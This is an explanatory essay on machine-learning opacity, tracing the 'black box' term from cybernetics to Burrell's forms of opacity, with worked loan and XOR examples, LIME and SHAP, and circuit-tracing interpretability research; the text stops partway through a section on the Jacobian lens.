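# Why machine-learning systems are called black boxes, and where judgement sits when people and models decide together

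## What "black box" means and where the term comes from

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. Engineers used the term in the 1940s for sealed electrical equipment. Since the early 2010s, journalists, lawyers and computer scientists have often applied it to machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The label matters most where such programs help to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends, which patients a hospital calls in, or which families a welfare office investigates. There it can refer to either of two separate problems. One is that nobody can follow the arithmetic inside the program, and the other is that nobody outside the organisation can find out how the program's output led to a decision.

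### A loan model, piece by piece

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay (the numbers here are invented). It needs a model, which is a mathematical function, fitted to data, that turns inputs into an output. A very simple one takes two facts about an applicant and computes

z = −4 + 3 × (share of income that goes to existing debts) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year)

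and then squeezes z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The numbers −4, 3 and 0.8 are the model's parameters. A program set them, rather than anyone at the bank, through a process called training. The program started from arbitrary values, compared the model's outputs with what past borrowers had done, shifted the values a little in whatever direction reduced the error, and repeated this until further shifts stopped helping.

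An applicant who spends 40% of her income on debts and has missed two payments has z = −4 + 1.2 + 1.6 = −1.2, which gives a score of about 0.23. The bank reads this as a 23% chance that she will not repay. To make a decision, the bank also needs a threshold, the score above which it treats an application differently. It would refuse her with a threshold of 0.20 but lend to her with a threshold of 0.25. Somebody at the bank chose the threshold, presumably by weighing expected losses against lost business; it did not come from training.

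The older way of writing such programs had no training step. An essayist in Eurozine, a European cultural magazine, describes a filter she wrote in 2008 to keep a Twitter bot from following spammers. It checked, for example, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link. An account gained a point for each "yes" and lost one for each "no", and the filter treated it as a spammer if it scored three or more. She chose the questions, the points and the cut-off herself. A programmer who uses machine learning still picks features that might matter, but the program sets their relative weight by trial and error on known examples.

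Anyone who can do school algebra can read the three-parameter loan model. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, which makes them much harder to follow.

### A method of study

Historians have not settled where the phrase started. Peter Galison, interviewed for Cabinet's *Ontology of the Enemy*, dates it to the Second World War and the era of radar, and has traced its popularity to an MIT laboratory whose staff housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. Harvard Design Magazine's *Black Box* places its origin in the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, where "black boxes" were primitive computers that guided night raids. Either way, the term is older than the aircraft flight recorder, which most people now think of first.

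After the war the term passed into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to it. In his version of the problem, an engineer is given a sealed box with terminals, may apply any voltage he likes, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby had in mind a real case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. He thought the same problem faced a doctor examining a patient with brain damage and a child learning to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

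The experimenter chooses which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch. He then keeps what Ashby called a protocol, a chronological record of input and output states, and checks whether the same state under the same input always leads to the same next state. In one worked example, the box has two input settings and four output states, f, g, h and j. Over 17 observations, f always leads to f under one setting and to h under the other. The remaining states behave just as regularly, so the experimenter can write down a table of transitions and use it to predict the box's behaviour. The table can't show what the box would have done from g under the other setting, because g appeared only once, at the start, and no input setting can bring it back.

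On Ashby's account, all anyone can learn from a black box is a re-coding of the protocol, the record of its inputs and outputs. Ashby also reported a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same outward behaviour. A long enough record can therefore show what a box does without showing how it does it.

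Ashby wrote that most experimenters regard the casing as a nuisance, but he wanted to accept it for a while and ask what an outsider can and cannot discover. The philosopher Mario Bunge took the same attitude in 1963, when he published a general mathematical theory of the black box. The theory treats the response as a function of the input, usually a nonlinear one, and covers boxes that transmit a signal perfectly, damp it or amplify it. Bunge called the theory superficial, meaning that it leaves aside both the structure of the box and the nature of the signals. It therefore applied to physical, biological and social systems.

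People can treat a system as a black box even when they can see inside it. Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, gives the example of a city's air pollution. A researcher who wants to know the city's total carbon dioxide emissions needs to know how much fuel enters the city, and tracing each tank to a building would only complicate the work. *Black-boxing* in this sense means choosing to ignore detail that does not matter for the purpose. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of machine learning in astronomy, distinguishes this from cases where the model really is opaque.

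### How it became a complaint

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the French sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" to describe a social process in which technical work becomes invisible through its own success. While a machine runs well, people pay attention to its inputs and outputs and forget the rest, so successful technology grows more obscure over time even if nobody hides anything. For example, staff at a bank whose loan score has worked for ten years may have stopped asking why the score counts missed payments over one year and not three.

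Worry about programs that no one understands is also older than present-day machine learning. The essay in Eurozine collects early statements of it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine's behaviour only long after it had acted. Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist, wrote in 1964 that cybernetics could in theory produce things whose structure nobody would understand. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described large programs that teams had assembled over years and that came into use after most of the original programmers had left. People had at least written the rules in those programs, whereas no one writes a learned parameter. Chris Volinsky, whose team worked on film recommendations for the Netflix Prize, told the essayist that the team's final solution combined more than 800 models and that there was no way to understand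 it fully.

The American law professor Frank Pasquale put the emphasis on secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015), which describes how credit raters, search engines and banks collect data on people and turn it into scores and rankings. A bad credit score, he noted, may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how the company calculated it. He described three ways a firm can keep information hidden. It can lock the information away (he called this real secrecy), rely on laws and contracts that oblige people to keep quiet, or obfuscate, for instance by answering a request with 30 million pages of documents.

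Pasquale called the result opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". He considered it remediable because he thought firms and laws had created it, so other laws could reduce it. At technology companies, he thought, secrecy mattered more than complexity. He did see a difficulty with disclosure rules, because financiers had responded to them by deliberately making transactions more complicated, and he wanted regulators to limit complexity where that happened.

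### Closed to whom?

In the loan example, the applicant sees a refusal, the loan officer sees the score of 0.23, and the bank's engineer sees the parameters −4, 3 and 0.8. The engineer can work out that one fewer missed payment would have lowered the score to about 0.12. The same function is a black box to the applicant but not to the engineer. More generally, the philosopher Carlos Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that opacity is relative to an agent and concerns what that agent does not know. Different people therefore need different explanations of the same system. An engineer may want the parameter values, while an applicant has more use for a statement of which facts about her counted against her.

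Observers lack knowledge for different reasons, and the most widely used sorting of those reasons comes from the researcher Jenna Burrell. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, looked at systems that classify and rank people or messages, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and distinguished three forms of opacity:

- *Secrecy.* A company or state keeps the workings to itself on purpose. The bank could publish its three parameters tomorrow and chooses not to.
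- *Technical illiteracy.* The workings are available, but the person looking at them lacks the training to read them. Publication does nothing for an applicant who has never met the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)); a course in statistics, or a friend who has taken one, would.
- *Mismatch.* The workings are available and the reader is an expert, and she still cannot turn them into reasons. As *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, quotes her, Burrell located the trouble between optimisation in "high-dimensionality", meaning over very many variables at once, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

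Pasquale's book is mostly about secrecy, and his hope for a remedy fits that form of opacity best. Disclosure cannot fix opacity caused by a mismatch. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) applies this point to the training process as well as the finished model. It argues that researchers with full access to how a network learns still do not understand why it learned what it did, so limited access cannot be the whole explanation.

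The forms of opacity are less distinct than a list makes them look. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which builds on Burrell, ties opacity to users as well as systems, and notes that a person who could understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because the machine has too many connections for anyone to check. That failure can be attributed to the machine or to the person's limited time, and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

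### Two kinds of opacity

Burrell's distinction concerns how a classifying system works. The refused applicant probably also wants to know why the bank turned her down and who decided that. The parameters are only part of the answer. Somebody chose to predict missed repayments rather than, say, profit per customer, and somebody set the threshold at 0.20. A loan officer may have had the power to lend anyway, and may or may not have looked at the file. The decision pathway consists of all these steps, human and machine, from the choice of what to predict to the action taken on a person.

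Opacity of computation means that it is hard to follow how a model turns a given input into its output. Opacity of the pathway means that it is hard to find out which step, and whose choice, determined an outcome.

Philosophy already had a definition broad enough for both. Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity when writing about computer simulations. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases him as saying that a process is opaque when the responsible person cannot survey its steps from input to output in time to use what she finds. The post adds that the process may be computational, social or natural.

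Either kind can occur without the other. Our bank's model has only three parameters, but its pathway could still be a mystery if nobody minuted the meeting that set the threshold and the officers never recorded their reasons for lending anyway. A hospital might use a neural network that no one can interpret, yet record who chose it, what score triggers a call, which doctor saw the alert and what she did. The bank's applicant would need better records rather than a more interpretable model, but the hospital's doctor could not learn from better records why the network flagged a scan.

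Decision pathways were opaque long before they included models. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* concedes this and says that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. It argues that the new form is worse, because a persistent person can question and overturn a flawed human judgement, while ordinary appeals can't keep up with a system that makes millions of decisions a day. The worry about scale is reasonable, but the paper seems too generous to human institutions, since a loan committee that kept no minutes was also hard to question.

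### Objections to the metaphor

Some writers would rather drop the phrase. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) argue that people who talk of black boxes come to picture an algorithm as separate from the people and institutions that build and use it, and then look for a secret inside. They compare this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. The public, they say, cannot learn what is at stake from published code alone. People can also gain a practical understanding of an algorithm without seeing its code, as drivers did when they found tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing.

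The drivers are a fair example, but they were in a good position to learn because they dealt with the pricing system repeatedly and could experiment with it, which is more or less Ashby's method. A loan applicant who has been refused once has no record of repeated trials to study, so disclosure is more useful to her.

Adam Elkus goes further in *All Boxes Are Black*, arguing that the term does more harm than good because nobody fully understands a pill or another person's mind either. He says it also draws attention away from the people who select a machine's data, decide where to use it and run the bureaucracy around it. But if every box is black, the term no longer distinguishes a three-parameter loan model from a network with billions of parameters, and that difference is worth having a word for. His complaint about the neglected bureaucracy holds even if some boxes aren't black.

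The artist and researcher Kevin Hamilton wrote in The Hedgehog Review that a user who calls a process a black box imagines herself standing outside it. His example is a Facebook user who discovers that an algorithm selects what appears in her feed. She changes her settings, tests what she has missed, and feels that she has gained some control over the algorithm, but the company can treat her adjustments as another kind of activity to design for. Borrowers who pay off a credit card just before they apply for a loan are in a similar position, because the bank trains its next model on records that include their behaviour.

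According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), scholars of government draw many general conclusions from studies of black-box systems, and this framing makes it easy to assume that an agency holds the data and trained the model itself. But an agency that buys its scores from a supplier may have neither the training data nor the parameters, in which case its staff cannot answer an applicant's question about them even if they want to.

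## Why the computation inside a learned model is hard to read

An agency that trained its own model and has every parameter on file may still be unable to explain a score. Its engineers can rerun the calculation, but they face the mismatch Burrell described between optimisation and human reasoning. Several features of learned models contribute to this mismatch, and a model can have only some of them.

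### Nobody chose the numbers

The bank's loan model gives each missed payment a weight of 0.8. For each of the small corrections that led to this value, the program worked out how fast the error would grow if the weight increased slightly. This rate is called the gradient, and it determines the size and direction of the correction:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

Suppose the training data include a past borrower who spent 40% of her income on debts and had missed two payments, and the model gave her a score of 0.23. She repaid, so the correct answer was 0. With the usual error measure for this kind of model, the gradient for the missed-payments weight is (0.23 − 0) × 2 = 0.46, and a step size of 0.01 lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.7954. If she had defaulted, the gradient would have been (0.23 − 1) × 2 = −1.54 and the weight would have risen to 0.8154. Training repeats this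 over thousands of borrowers until the increases and decreases roughly cancel.

The essayist who wrote the Twitter filter could say why she treated 17 links in 20 tweets as suspicious, but people at the bank can only say that 0.8 fitted the records. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik sees an advantage as well as a drawback in letting training set the values, because it often finds solutions that no one would have thought of.

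A learned model can also find patterns that no one would want to act on. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would have withheld from these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

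### Inputs interact

In the loan model, one more missed payment always adds 0.8 to z, whatever else is in the application. This multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2. The weight alone fully describes the effect of one more missed payment. A neural network usually has no such weight, and even a network with only two internal units can lack one.

A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is max(0, total), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose x1 is 1 if an applicant changed jobs in the past year and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if she moved house and 0 if not. Either change alone might be a sign of trouble, while both together might mean she relocated for a better job. The bank therefore wants an output of 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

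A points score can't flag only the applicants who have changed jobs or moved home but not both. Suppose a job change adds *a* points, a move adds *b*, and the bank flags anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off *t*. Someone with neither change has 0 points and should not be flagged, so *t* must be at least 0. Each change alone should lead to a flag, so *a* and *b* must both exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the bank wrongly flags the applicant who relocated and made both changes. Ma (2025) makes the same point geometrically in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*. If the four cases are the corners of a square, the two that should be flagged are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

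A network with two units can do it:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 (new job) | x2 (moved) | h1 | h2 | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We will call this the counting network, because h1 counts the changes and h2 is positive only when there are two. A new job raises the output from 0 to 1 for an applicant who stayed in her home, and lowers it from 1 to 0 for one who moved. Both weights attached to x1 are +1, so a reader can't tell from them which will happen. The reader has to know x2 and trace the calculation through to the −2 at the end. With two inputs, the reader can list all four cases, but 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations.

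Now take a different network:

output = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

The difference network gives the same four outputs without counting anything. One unit is positive when the applicant changed jobs without moving, and the other when she moved without changing jobs. An observer with a complete record of inputs and outputs can't tell which of the two networks produced it. Shannon made the same point about electrical circuits.

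If the observer could feed in fractions, she could tell the two networks apart, because at x1 = x2 = 0.5 the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. Other pairs of networks agree on every possible input. For example, doubling the weights going into h1 and halving the weight coming out of it changes the parameters but not the function.

Trained networks can perform a task about equally well while relying on different numbers of internal components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd. All 30 were right every time, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the task, judged by a fixed threshold, had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The study also compared GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with five models of the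 same design on a simple grammatical task. All six were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three attention heads (components that move information between words), while the others needed two. The exact counts depend on where the researchers set the threshold, so they matter less than the fact that they differ.

Looking inside a network doesn't always settle how it computes its answer either. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a network on XOR that was small enough to search exhaustively. They counted 56 logical formulas of limited size that express XOR. When they tried to match two candidate formulas to the activity inside a single network, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. An engineer who stopped at the first match would have thought it was the only explanation.

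### One unit, several concepts

Both h1 and h2 stood for something that could be described in a few words, but units in larger networks often do not. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes units that researchers found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One was highly active for pictures of lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Such units are called polysemantic. A single concept can also correspond to a pattern across many units, with no one unit standing for it. This is called a distributed representation.

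One possible reason is economy. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two units. If every colour needs its own unit, there is no room for the third. But the network can give each colour a pair of values:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Drawn on paper, the three colours' pairs are arrows at equal angles around a circle. To test for a colour, a later part of the network multiplies each unit's current value by the matching number in that colour's pair and adds the two results. A red object gets 1 on the test for red and −1/2 on the tests for green and blue, and the max(0, total) step turns both negatives into 0. Two units are therefore enough to distinguish three colours. But the first unit is 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, so anyone who inspects it alone will struggle to tell what it is for.

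The scheme breaks down when several colours appear at once. Red and green together add up to (1/2, √3/2), and the test for each then gives only half its full value. All three together cancel to (0, 0), which is the same as no colour at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of storage, known as superposition. The concepts must be rare enough that few of them occur together, and the network must be able to tolerate some interference.

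Units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has three units and three concepts, with "noun" stored as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives an example in which these are re-coded as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). Every unit now mixes all three concepts, even though each concept could have had its own unit. If the next layer undoes the re-coding, the system's visible behaviour doesn't change. Steps like max(0, total) discourage this mixing because they act on one unit at a time, but they don't prevent it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units also turn up in models with spare capacity.

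*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats widespread polysemantic units as an established observation and superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The difference matters to researchers who develop methods for reading trained networks. If units are polysemantic only because the network re-codes its concepts, the re-coding can in principle be reversed exactly, but under superposition, concepts share too little space and interfere with one another. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), units with a single meaning can sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, and may represent only the network's most frequent or important concepts.

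### Too many steps

Large language models perform billions of multiplications for each word they produce. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 32 years to do a billion.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* observes that a benefits system with thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can also be too large for anyone to hold in mind. But a caseworker can look up any one of those rules and see what it concerns, such as how long a claimant has been unemployed. People cope with large systems by summarising the parts they aren't looking at, which is much harder in a network whose units have no stable meaning and whose inputs change one another's effects. Someone who finished the 32 years of arithmetic would have the model's output, but no explanation of it shorter than the arithmetic itself.

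### What it would take to understand a model

*Solving the Black Box Problem* quotes Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if she could cite it to explain another step or the result. Humphreys also defines a stronger category, essential opacity, for cases in which she cannot in practice come to know those elements with the time, money and computing power she has. Better tools can therefore shrink this category.

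On this definition, a system may still be opaque to an engineer who has a full list of its parameters. If an image classifier stores "wheel" as a pattern over hundreds of units, she would need to cite that pattern, which isn't on her list.

Lipton breaks the idea of a transparent model into three tests. *Simulatability* asks whether a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* asks whether each input, parameter and intermediate step has a meaning she can put into words. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, and whether anyone can show in advance that it will arrive at a good solution. A model can pass one test and fail another:

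| Model | Can a person run it by hand? | Does each part have a meaning? | Is the training procedure understood? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan model with three parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes, there is one best solution and training finds it |
| The same kind of model with 10,000 inputs | No | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes, given enough data |
| Counting network | Yes | Yes | No, training might end with the difference network, or get stuck |
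| Language model with billions of parameters | No | Some parts | No |

Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs. Even a weight that looks clear can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton adds that humans also fail all three tests.

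The right test also depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* borrows a scheme with six roles and applies it to a loan system. The operator is the bank teller who types in the data and needs to know what each field means and which output to pass on. The executor is the back-office employee who uses that output to decide. The decision-subject is the applicant, and the data-subjects are earlier borrowers whose records were used in training. The creators are the engineers, who need to know about the variables between input and output so that they can repair them. Examiners, such as regulators, want to establish whether the system complies with privacy and discrimination law. An engineer would get some use from running the model by hand, but an examiner would learn little from it about how the bank treats one group compared with another.

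### How the model learned and how it changed

Even a complete understanding of a finished model would not explain why training produced that model rather than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* calls this missing explanation learning opacity. Researchers wrote the update rule, but they mostly can't predict its results, even roughly, without running it.

The paper gives three reasons. First, training is sensitive to how researchers draw the random starting values. In one experiment, two versions of a network drew their starting values from bell curves that differed in a single parameter, and one trained successfully while the other never converged. Second, training involves feedback. When the loan model's weight moved from 0.8 to 0.7954, the size of the step depended on the score of 0.23, which depended on all three parameters. The change in the weight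 then altered the next step for all of them. Third, the result depends on the training data and their order. In another experiment, a change to one training image, too faint for a person to see, flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

The paper concludes that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, since a training process without these properties would be a different process. This seems plausible for learning opacity, although the argument rests partly on an analogy with natural systems such as the weather. The argument is weaker for finished models. Training might produce either the counting network or the difference network, depending on the starting values, and it may be impossible to predict which, but both networks are easy to read once they are trained.

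Organisations also retrain models as conditions change. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the parameters change from −4, 3 and 0.8 to −4, 3.5 and 0.6. An applicant who spends 40% of her income on debts and has missed two payments now scores 0.198 rather than 0.23, so with a threshold of 0.20 the bank lends to her. An applicant with debts at 60% and one missed payment now scores 0.21 rather than 0.198, so the bank refuses him. A loan officer can compare the two lists of parameters and see that debts now count for more and missed payments for less. She would learn nothing from comparing two lists of a billion numbers.

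In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for experts' inability to explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before a diagnostic system is updated and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer version is not necessarily better on this case, and methods that explain a single output deal only with the version now running. Two hospitals' copies of a system can also give different outputs for the same input at the same time, if each hospital updates its copy on its own patients' data.

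Developers can limit the surprises by measuring compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. But raising that share tends to reduce how much the update improves the model overall.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague what changed. This is an advantage, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because, as Lipton points out, people also produce their explanations after the fact, and these are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached the answer.

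### Are readable models accurate enough?

Much of this difficulty would be avoidable if a simple model did the job equally well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that models people can read appear to perform as well as black boxes in many cases. As Hatherley reports her argument, organisations making high-stakes decisions should therefore use a readable model unless they have a clear and compelling justification for a black box. Hatherley thinks readable models would also remove update opacity.

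Rudin made this claim mainly about tabular data, meaning records with named columns such as income, age and missed payments. The best modern methods for such data are much more flexible than the loan model. A generalised additive model, for example, replaces each fixed weight with a curve. The first few missed payments might raise the risk steeply and later ones hardly at all, and a loan officer can see this on the plotted curve. The model still just adds together the contributions of the separate columns, so a purely additive model can't compute XOR. Explainable boosting machines, a popular variety of generalised additive model, get round this by adding terms for selected pairs of columns, and a reader can plot each term as a grid.

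The evidence for tabular data favours Rudin but is incomplete. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but note that it covered a narrow range of methods. Their own, much larger study compared 16 readable methods on 216 real-world datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) did best. On the 79 that involved sorting cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do best on it.

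The study compared readable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much less accurate they are than black boxes, if at all. It measured readability by proxies such as the size of a decision tree and did not test whether people understood the results. It did find that methods that search for very compact models took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The extra training time is probably not much of an obstacle for a bank that retrains its model twice a year.

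Even a simple model can be hard to read when its inputs are images or text. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two small decision trees trained on images of digits. The first used features that a person can understand, such as the number of corners, and performed poorly. The second, of the same depth, used 784 raw pixel values and did much better, reaching 50% accuracy, but there was no way to tell why it split on those particular pixels. Decision trees are a standard example of a readable model, and this one was small enough to run by hand, but it lacked decomposability because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing on its own.

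A column headed "missed payments" has a meaning before training begins, because somebody defined and recorded it. With images and text, the model has to build its own concepts from pixels or fragments of words, and most of the information lies in how these combine. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* says that simpler models struggle with such data and that black boxes compensate for their lack of transparency with better performance. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, describe the same pattern in physics, where simple models are fairly easy to interpret but capture only relatively simple relations. Nobody has built a language model that writes fluent prose and whose computation a person can read from end to end.

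The typology goes further and calls the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability a technical inevitability. This is true in the sense that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't fit the training data better than the best model overall. But the gap may be zero, and a simpler model sometimes does better on new cases because it has picked up less noise, so the gap has to be measured for each task. The typology also warns that when a model has to stay simple, the easiest way to reach acceptable average performance may be to fit the majority and neglect minority groups or unusual cases.

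Some organisations have knowingly accepted less accuracy. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network that he could not explain and a less accurate model based on rules. The company was mathematically sophisticated and cared about every percentage point, but it chose the rules. In a technical report that Lipton cites, the American credit-scoring firm FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, the same type of model as our bank's. A less accurate model need not lead to worse decisions. Hatherley argues that the joint performance of the person and the model is what counts, and that a doctor may do better with a model whose workings she can see than with a more accurate one that she can't question.

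## What researchers can now read inside a model, and whether it is needed

An organisation that prefers an accurate model to a readable one can still try to explain what the model does. Some methods work from outside the model, and others examine its internal activity. Language models also write out reasoning in ordinary words.

### Explaining one output from outside

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a second method produces afterwards. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, don't need the model's parameters. They feed the model altered versions of a case and record its outputs, much as Ashby's engineer did with his sealed box.

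LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It makes many slightly altered copies of one case, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The copies most like the original have the most influence on the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation. The loan applicant with a score of 0.23 spends 40% of her income on debts and has missed two payments. From copies with one to three missed payments, LIME would estimate that each missed payment adds about 14 percentage points to her risk. The second actually adds 11 points and the third 17, so the explanation is roughly right for her. A loan officer who applied the same weights to someone with ten missed payments would get a risk of well over 100%.

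Whoever runs LIME chooses how far the copies can differ from the original, and the result depends on that choice. Some copies may also have a combination of facts that no real applicant has, in which case the explanation partly describes how the model treats people who do not exist.

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", assigns each input a share of the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a baseline, such as a typical applicant. It switches the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, notes how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised this rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

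This works perfectly on the loan model, at least for z, the total before the model converts it into a probability. If the baseline is someone who spends 30% of her income on debts and has missed one payment, her z is −2.3 and our applicant's is −1.2. Of the 1.1 difference, SHAP attributes 0.3 to debts and 0.8 to the extra missed payment, whichever one it switches first.

The order matters when inputs interact. The counting network described earlier gives 1 for an applicant who has either changed jobs or moved house, and 0 for one who has done both or neither. Suppose the applicant has done both and the baseline is someone who has done neither:

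| Order of switching | Credit to new job | Credit to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New job first | +1 | −1 |
| Move first | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives both inputs a contribution of zero, although changing either one would flip the output. If the engineer instead uses the average of the four possible applicants as the baseline, each input's contribution is −0.25. Both explanations follow the rule correctly, and the applicant could receive either.

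The difference network computes the same four outputs in a different way, so its SHAP values are identical. A LIME explanation of either network would be a weighted sum, which is not how either network works. Post-hoc explanations can therefore match a model's outputs closely and still misstate its mechanism. Wetzel and colleagues call an account of how inputs relate to outputs a functional interpretation, and an account of the operations in between a mechanistic one. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again may need only a functional interpretation.

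### Tracing a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal parts of a trained network and what each computes. Its main obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, work around this by building a substitute for part of the network.

The researchers train a second component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what certain parts of the original network do. They design it so that only a few of its units, called features, are active at once, which makes each feature more likely to have one recognisable meaning. They give the combined system a prompt and trace which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows.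 *Circuit Tracing* presents such graphs for simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and the two together gave 95. Nobody had programmed the model to add this way or expected it from the model's answers.

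The graph describes the substitute, though, which only approximates the original. Researchers can check a graph by altering a feature's activity in the original network and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free software library for applying the method, which its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

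### Reading words from the middle of a network

A newer method produces a list of words instead of a diagram. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, and later layers read and update that list. The model converts only the final list directly into a prediction of the next token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) try to translate the earlier lists of numbers into words.

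For each layer, they measured how a small change in each number would alter the final list, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts and stored them in a table, J. To read a list h from the middle of the network, they compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for turning the final list into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The output ranks the words that this activity tends to make the model write, now or later. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

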